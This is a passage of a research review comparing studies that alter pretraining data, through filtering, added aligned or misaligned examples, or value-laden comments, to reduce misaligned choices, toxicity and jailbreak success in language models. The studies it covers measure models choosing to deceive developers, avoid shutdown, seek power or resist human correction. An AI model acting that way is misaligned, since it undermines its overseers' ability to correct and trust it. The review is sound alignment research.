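The aligned examples had by far the largest effect. On the questions with matching documents, the model may only have learned the expected answers. The fall from 40% to 6% on the other questions shows that the effect extends to new situations. However, the same language model wrote both sets of questions, so the aligned options may also share a recognizable style.

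The misaligned examples had no effect on the questions without matching documents. Their six-point effect on the other questions is hard to judge with only one training run per condition. Tice and colleagues report the variation between eight versions of the prompt, but this does not measure how much results would vary if the same training run were repeated. They also reshuffled the training text when they added synthetic documents throughout, so data order differs between those runs and the baseline. Each run took about 20,000 H100-hours, and repeating the experiment with several seeds was beyond their budget. Data order is unlikely to explain the much larger effect of the aligned examples.

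Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training on 2.15 million example conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They tested the models with and without an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. With the instruction, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned examples.

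The model trained on misaligned examples was slightly more misaligned than the unfiltered one at first, but less misaligned after further training. Li and colleagues found the same reversal with toxic text, and Tice and colleagues suggest that their own result may have a similar cause. The further training contained little about deception or seeking power, so it is hard to judge how well more targeted training would have worked.

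Adding aligned examples throughout training lowered average accuracy on seven tests of general ability to 45%, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66% to 55%. Tice and colleagues also trained versions in which the examples appeared only late in training, but measuring the effect of timing requires separate comparisons.

### When larger models do better without a filter

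Rathi and Radford found that filtering has a larger effect as models grow, whereas Mohri and colleagues found that its benefits disappear. The two teams asked different questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

Mohri and colleagues studied filters that developers use to improve the general quality of web text. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. The loosest kept 50% of the sample, and the strictest, which produces the DCLM-Baseline corpus, kept 2%. They then trained models of several sizes for widely varying numbers of steps, often repeating the same text many times, and looked for the lowest prediction error on three other text collections.

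With the smallest model (15 million parameters), the unfiltered sample never overtook four of the five filtered ones and seemed unlikely to do so with more training. From 330 million parameters upward, it eventually beat all five. Because the ranking of the samples reverses, changing the unit of measurement cannot remove the interaction between data and model size. The reversal appears only when the model is large enough and trained for long enough, so a developer who trained the larger models only briefly would still prefer a filter.

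Part of the reason is that strict filters leave very little text. Two percent of the sample is about 14 million tokens, which a large model soon exhausts. With larger samples, filtering remained useful for longer. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook text selected by the RefinedWeb filter after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens, and ten through 10 billion.

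From this trend, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on an unfiltered Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on its RefinedWeb version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample had only 10 billion tokens, but it implies that quality filters remain worthwhile with the compute used today.

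Both results make sense if larger models learn more from the text that a filter removes. Consider the cost of filtering, measured as the increase in prediction error on some test text:

```
cost of filtering = loss with filtered training text − loss with unfiltered text
```

In both studies, filtering hurts performance more as models get larger. Rathi and Radford measured performance on medical text, which their filter was meant to reduce. Mohri and colleagues measured it on general text, where a large drop is a reason not to filter. Filtering helped their small models but hurt their large, thoroughly trained ones.

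A safety filter can therefore become more effective as models get larger, while a quality filter becomes less useful. The amount of text removed also matters. O'Brien and colleagues removed less than a tenth of their documents and found no clear loss of general ability. The quality filters removed at least half of the text.

One finding by Mohri and colleagues could still be a problem for safety filters. They added documents with their words randomly shuffled, and with enough training, the 330M model benefited from most of these mixtures. They suggest that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still places "France" and "Paris" close together. If larger models can learn from such poor material, they may learn more from the hazardous fragments that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford found no sign of this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and the effect of their filter was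 still growing at that size. Neither study shows whether that growth would continue in much larger models.

### Knowledge and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues offer an explanation for why filtering worked so well for biology but had mixed results for toxicity. They distinguish knowledge, such as scientific facts, from tendencies, such as using insults or trying to comply with harmful requests. Precise knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents should prevent a model from learning it. A tendency needs little precise knowledge, and a model can easily pick it up from a prompt or a little further training.

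O'Brien and colleagues tested two models with 1.7 billion parameters that Maini and others had trained, one on ordinary data and one on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. Both models had also been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave the models 250 harmful requests and had another language model judge whether they tried to comply and whether their answers would work.

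Further training on 3,900 examples of compliance made the filtered model comply nearly as easily as the ordinary one. When a prompt contained several examples of compliance, the filtered model was considerably more vulnerable than the ordinary one. Filtering failed to protect against either attack, but circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining, protected both models well. These results support the explanation, but they come from one pair of fairly small models.

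Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8B models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused held-out health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often. After document filtering, however, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-removal model only needed to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxicity filtering does not create such a clear boundary, because most words in an insult also appear in harmless text.

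The study by Tice and colleagues is the strongest evidence against a simple version of the explanation. Choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action is a tendency, yet removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, and from 40% to 22% on the other questions. Before any treatment, the model that Li and colleagues trained on clean text was also less toxic than the one they trained with 10% toxic text. Filtering can evidently change tendencies, but it is doubtful whether the change survives later training and deliberate attacks.

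The filtered model in the study by Tice and colleagues may also have lacked knowledge. Without much text about AI, it would have learned little about why a system might deceive its developers or avoid being shut down, so it may have been less able to interpret the misaligned options. That would fit better with the explanation by O'Brien and colleagues, but it would also make knowledge and tendencies hard to distinguish. A model can still make aligned choices without lacking this knowledge. The model with the best results had trained on all the ordinary text about AI, and many of its additional documents described an AI system considering a harmful action before rejecting it.

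Precise knowledge can also be hard to remove. OLMo 2 still learned many common facts, such as the capitals of countries, after Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that mentioned both terms of a fact, such as a country and its capital. Specialized biology appears in far fewer documents, and O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the first step of training. How widely the relevant text is spread through the corpus may therefore predict the success of filtering better than whether the target is a fact or a tendency.

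The existing studies can't separate these possibilities, because the models trained without biological knowledge and those trained without toxic text also differ in size, the rest of their training data and later training. A direct test would start from one corpus and remove specialized knowledge in one run, widely known facts in another and toxic text in a third, taking out the same number of tokens each time. Every model would then go through the same later training and attacks. Running the experiment at two or more model sizes, with several seeds, would also give the first estimate of how the effect of filtering on toxicity changes with size.

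## Whether it matters when the data are changed

Developers who filter or rewrite their training text usually do so from the first step. Repeating only the end of training with altered data takes less compute, but it may not predict the effect of altering the data from the start. Late text has less influence because the learning rate is low and the model has already formed most of its habits, but what the model learns from it is also less likely to be overwritten because little text follows. The balance between these effects may differ between behaviors.

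Most models that people use also go through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant by training it on instructions and conversations. Users may then fine-tune the assistant further. A change to the pretraining text has little practical value if these stages erase its effects.

Three studies varied when the data were changed. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) began adding safety-related text at different points in pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) placed the same added text either throughout pretraining or only in midtraining. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) divided specialized text between pretraining and post-training.

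| Study | Model sizes | When the added text appears | Amount of added text | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7B | from 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining to the end | larger with an earlier start | mathematics |
| Minder and colleagues | 1.7B and 3B | throughout, in midtraining, or both | equal, but doubled for "both" | chemistry |
| Feng and colleagues | 135M and 1B | partly in pretraining, the rest in post-training | equal in one experiment | chemistry, music or instructions |

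### Starting safety text later

Sam and colleagues trained 1.7B models on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. They began adding treated versions of harmful pages at 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through training, using data that Maini and others had prepared. Before the 20% and 60% starting points, the models trained only on text rated as safe. Another model trained only on safe text to the end. Some treated pages kept their factual content but gained an explanation of the risks, and the most harmful pages became conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In one set of runs, the researchers also scattered a special warning token through harmful text.

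They generated answers in two ways. Ordinary sampling picks each token from the ten most likely. SafeBeam, which needs the warning token, keeps ten candidate answers and repeatedly drops the half that the model is most likely to follow with that token. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest rate of harmful answers.

| Stage | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
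| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |

Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as these mathematics problems, can still weaken a model's refusals. Sam and colleagues describe only the starts of 0% and 20% as beneficial under ordinary sampling after this fine-tuning, so the 60% start had apparently lost its advantage. They plot the rates of harmful answers but don't give the values.

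An automated search for strings that make a model comply gave a different ranking. Models that started at 20% or 60% resisted the search much better than the others with SafeBeam, but the starting point made no noticeable difference with ordinary sampling.

Starting earliest did not obviously reduce general ability. Average accuracy on seven tests was 37.2% for a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% with safe text only. The model's internal representations separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when the treated text was introduced earlier, especially with warning tokens. That may be why SafeBeam worked best with the earliest start.

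Starting earlier also means training on more treated text. The mixture that contains it covers 600 billion tokens when introduced at 0% of training, 480 billion at 20% and 240 billion at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that quantity cannot explain everything because the models trained on the most treated text were not consistently the safest. However, there could be a best amount of treated text, just as Li and colleagues found a best share of toxic text. Comparing equal amounts introduced at different points would separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

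Every treated run keeps the new mixture until the end of pretraining. The latest switch happens with 40% of training left, so the study does not show the effect of changing only the last few percent. Each run took about 5,000 H100-hours, and apparently none was repeated. The reported variation in safety scores comes from sampling answers repeatedly.

Both Feng and colleagues and Minder and colleagues cite this study as evidence that safety interventions work better when they are made earlier. The results support that claim for SafeBeam but not for ordinary sampling.

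### The same comments throughout or at the end

Minder and colleagues added comments, which they call reflections, to about 10% of their training documents. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, privacy and the use of power. An existing language model read part of each selected document and wrote a first-person comment based on the constitution. They wanted to give the future assistant a character with known values, which post-training would then attach to its role. Half of the selected text came from documents that a classifier rated as harmful, and the rest was benign. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the 500 billion training tokens.

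They trained five versions of the model:

- The baseline trained on the original documents without comments.
- The filtered model skipped the documents rated as harmful.
- The model annotated throughout trained on the baseline's documents in the same order, with comments inserted in place.
- The midtraining-only model branched off from the baseline just before the learning rate began to fall, then trained on the comments.
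- The model annotated twice branched off from the one annotated throughout at the same point, then trained on the comments again.

The model could not use a comment when processing the document text after it, so it processed that text as if the comment were absent. This makes the comparison between the baseline and the model trained on annotated data throughout less confounded than is usual for two models trained from scratch.

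All five then received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations. The language model that had written the comments also wrote the answers, with the same constitution in its instructions.

There were three main kinds of test. The constitution test has 678 questions with four possible actions, only one of which follows the constitution. AIRiskDilemmas presents two actions, at least one of them risky, such as deceiving users or seeking power. Eight sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, measured resistance to attack. These are the results for the 3B models:

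| Model | Following the constitution | Risky choices in dilemmas | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.2% | reference | lower |
| Filtered | below both models annotated from the start | no clear improvement | lower |
| Annotated throughout | 66.7% | 18.2 points fewer | higher |
| Midtraining only | slightly better than baseline | no clear improvement | slightly above annotated throughout |
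| Annotated twice | close to annotated throughout | close to annotated throughout | highest, with midtraining only |

The dilemmas were not part of the training, so fewer risky choices suggest that the model learned more than the rules in its constitution. The one exception was dilemmas about resisting human correction, where the baseline made the fewest risky choices. An overall improvement can hide a problem with a behavior that is very important for safety.

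The filtered run is a weak test of filtering because the classifier flagged many harmless documents. When Minder and colleagues used another model to check 975 documents that the classifier had rated most harmful, it gave the same rating to only 2.7% and rated 61% benign.

### Other differences between the midtraining runs

The midtraining-only model did not fail on the dilemmas because it saw too few comments. Minder and colleagues gave it the same comments as the model annotated throughout. Its last stage also ran for 72,895 steps, compared with 25,431 in the stage it replaced, because each sequence held only one document and a lot of padding. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up and then fell in a straight line to zero. A stretch with a linear rise or fall contributes half as much per step as one at the peak rate, so the last stage's share of the summed learning rate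 is

```
constant stage:  254,313 − 3,000 − 25,431 = 225,882
warm-up:         3,000 / 2                =   1,500
midtraining:     72,895 / 2               =  36,448

share = 36,448 / (225,882 + 1,500 + 36,448) = 14%
```

This is roughly ten times the 1.3% share for the last 7% of Pythia's training. If even this much late training on the comments left the dilemma scores unchanged, a Pythia-style replay could easily miss the effect.

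But the two runs differ in more than timing. The model annotated throughout trained on both the documents and their comments, while the midtraining-only model trained on the comments alone, with the annotated documents as context. Minder and colleagues tested a related change in a smaller model annotated throughout, by not training it on the text of harmful documents. It followed the constitution little better than the baseline but resisted jailbreaks slightly better, much like the midtraining-only model. Learning each comment together with its document may therefore matter more than starting early. A midtraining run that trained on both would test this.

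The model trained on comments throughout pretraining was also trained on them at the end. Comparing it with the midtraining-only model therefore shows the difference between spreading the comments out and concentrating them at the end, but not whether comments confined to the beginning would have a lasting effect.

Run-to-run variation is another concern because Minder and colleagues report no repeated runs, and their confidence intervals cover only the choice of test questions. The two models whose data were annotated from the start share most of one pretraining run, and the baseline and midtraining-only models share most of another, so agreement within each pair is not an independent repetition. Chang, Kuo and colleagues found that models trained with the same data recipe can differ considerably in how often they refuse harmful requests.

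Branching saved computing time. The 3B midtraining stage took about 1,900 hours on Nvidia's GH200 processors, compared with 6,300 for a full run. Minder and colleagues estimate that with most of the padding removed, midtraining would take about as much computing time as the stage it replaced, which was a tenth of the run.

### Two scales that differ in more than size

Minder and colleagues also trained all five versions at 1.7B parameters on 100 billion tokens. The table compares the model trained on annotated data throughout with the baseline.

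| Benefit of annotating throughout | 1.7B, 100B tokens | 3B, 500B tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices | 2.2 points | 18.2 points | 16.0 points |
| Constitution test, all questions | 11 points | 11.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Constitution test, hard questions | about 6 points | about 18 points | about 12 points |

The advantage over midtraining alone grew too, from about 4 to 19 points on the dilemmas and from about 7 to 14 on the hard constitution questions. Midtraining alone did slightly better on jailbreaks at both scales.

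These differences in the benefit of the comments can't be attributed to model size alone. The large model trained on about 167 tokens per parameter, compared with about 59 for the small one, and on about five times as many comments. The two models also have somewhat different architectures. Minder and colleagues therefore describe the benefit as growing with the pretraining budget.

The small models may also have been too weak for the tests. On the full constitution test, where guessing gives 25%, the scores were:

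| 1.7B model | Score |
|---|---|
| Annotated throughout | 37% |
| Annotated twice | 36% |
| Filtered | 30% |
| Midtraining only | 28% |
| Baseline | 26% |

If a model cannot follow a dilemma, its answers cannot show whether the comments changed its values. The smallest Pythia models may have had the same problem with the WinoBias questions.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the 16-point interaction, because the standard deviation between runs would have to be about 4 points to put the result in doubt. Nobody has measured that standard deviation for these dilemmas.

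The constant learning rate makes it possible to separate the effects of size and training length with little extra compute. Researchers could take the 3B baseline and annotated runs at 90 billion tokens, lower the learning rate to zero over the next 10 billion, and apply the same post-training. Comparing the resulting models with the 1.7B models would show the effect of size at 100 billion tokens, and comparing them with the finished 3B models would show the effect of longer training. Each branch would take about 130 GPU-hours plus post-training, if suitable checkpoints and optimizer states are available.

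### Effects that appear only after later training

Before post-training, the 3B model trained on annotated data throughout scored 52.1% on the constitution test and the baseline scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After post-training, the gap was 11.5 points, and on the dilemmas the gap grew from 2.8 to 18.2 points. The prompts differed between the two stages, so the scores can't be compared across stages, but the gaps are still informative. Someone who tested only the pretrained models would have concluded that the comments had little effect.

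The larger dilemma effect also depended on the answers used in post-training. Most of the advantage over the baseline disappeared when Minder and colleagues used the original answers from their source datasets. Pretraining seems to have prepared the model to learn certain values from matching conversations. Varying the share of safety conversations from 0% to 60% did not remove the advantage. Tice and colleagues also found improvements that lasted through post-training, although their main comparison used examples added throughout.

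Feng and colleagues studied hidden effects of this kind in a simpler setting. They pretrained 135M-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on text about music, then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Some models had already trained on part of the music text during pretraining. After thorough post-training, all the models predicted music text about equally well, but after the chemistry training, the models that had trained on music text during pretraining had forgotten less.

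These models had trained on more music text in total, so Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that trained on the music text exactly once. They put 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the text in pretraining and the rest in post-training. Putting more of it in pretraining made the models worse at predicting music text before the chemistry training but better afterward. The researchers conclude that splitting the text between the two stages is best, but they also report that forgetting decreased consistently as the pretraining share rose. Putting all of it in pretraining would therefore be best for retention alone, while a split makes sense if the developer also cares about performance before fine-tuning.

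To explain the result, they analyze a network with two linear layers. For a single feature, such a network multiplies the input x by two weights, a and b. If the correct multiplier is s, training changes the weights in proportion to

```
output:       a · b · x
change in a:  b · (s − a·b)
change in b:  a · (s − a·b)
```

The weights cannot change if both are zero, and if both are tiny they grow slowly, though faster for larger s. A feature needed only for music stays near zero during ordinary pretraining because it doesn't help predict web text. Mixing in a small fraction of music text can be enough to make it grow.

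Post-training can then use this feature. Without it, the network has to change features it also needs for other text, and fine-tuning on chemistry overwrites those changes. The argument holds only if chemistry text never uses the music feature. Real networks are also less restricted, since Chang and colleagues found that OLMo could learn invented facts late in pretraining.

Feng and colleagues found a similar benefit from early exposure at 1B parameters, but they did not estimate whether the benefit depends on model size. They measured prediction error rather than safety, and their late condition placed the text in post-training, not at the end of pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) also recommends using specialized text as early as possible, but to improve performance in a particular subject.

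### How well a late change lasts

Gains in resistance to jailbreaks survived post-training at least as well when the data were changed only during midtraining as when they were changed throughout. The midtraining change did not clearly improve choices in moral dilemmas after post-training. Minder and colleagues suggest that training on the comments shortly before post-training strengthens the refusals that post-training teaches.

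Sam and colleagues measured harmful answers but not values. Under ordinary sampling, they found that safety did not depend on changing the data from the first training step. The two studies therefore conflict less than their general conclusions about timing suggest.

The studies differ on what happens after harmless fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues found that timing helped most clearly after they trained their models on mathematics. When Minder and colleagues trained their models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Annotating throughout gave no clear protection against this rise, though the models trained on annotated data from the start kept their lead on the dilemmas and the constitution test. Mixing in 3,000 safety conversations from post-training brought the success rate back to about 2% for every model.

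Differences in the added text may explain the disagreement. Sam and colleagues included explicit refusals in pretraining, while the comments mostly expressed values. Sam and colleagues also put their treated text in a mixture of at least 240 billion tokens, while the comments totaled only 2.7 billion. The fine-tuning data differed as well, so the two studies cannot show which difference matters.

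A late replay that changes a model's behavior is still good evidence that the text can influence that behavior. A replay without an effect is much harder to interpret, because the model may have formed the behavior earlier, or the change may appear only after post-training. Researchers can check the second possibility by giving the edited and unedited branches the same post-training. They could do this with EleutherAI's altered Pythia models without repeating any pretraining.

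None of these experiments confines the changed text to the beginning of pretraining. A direct test would insert the same block of text near the start, in the middle or near the end of a long stage with a constant learning rate. All the runs would continue to the same final step and receive identical post-training. Because the amount of text and the learning rate would be the same in each run, any difference beyond run-to-run variation would come from the model's state when it was trained on the text and from the training that followed.
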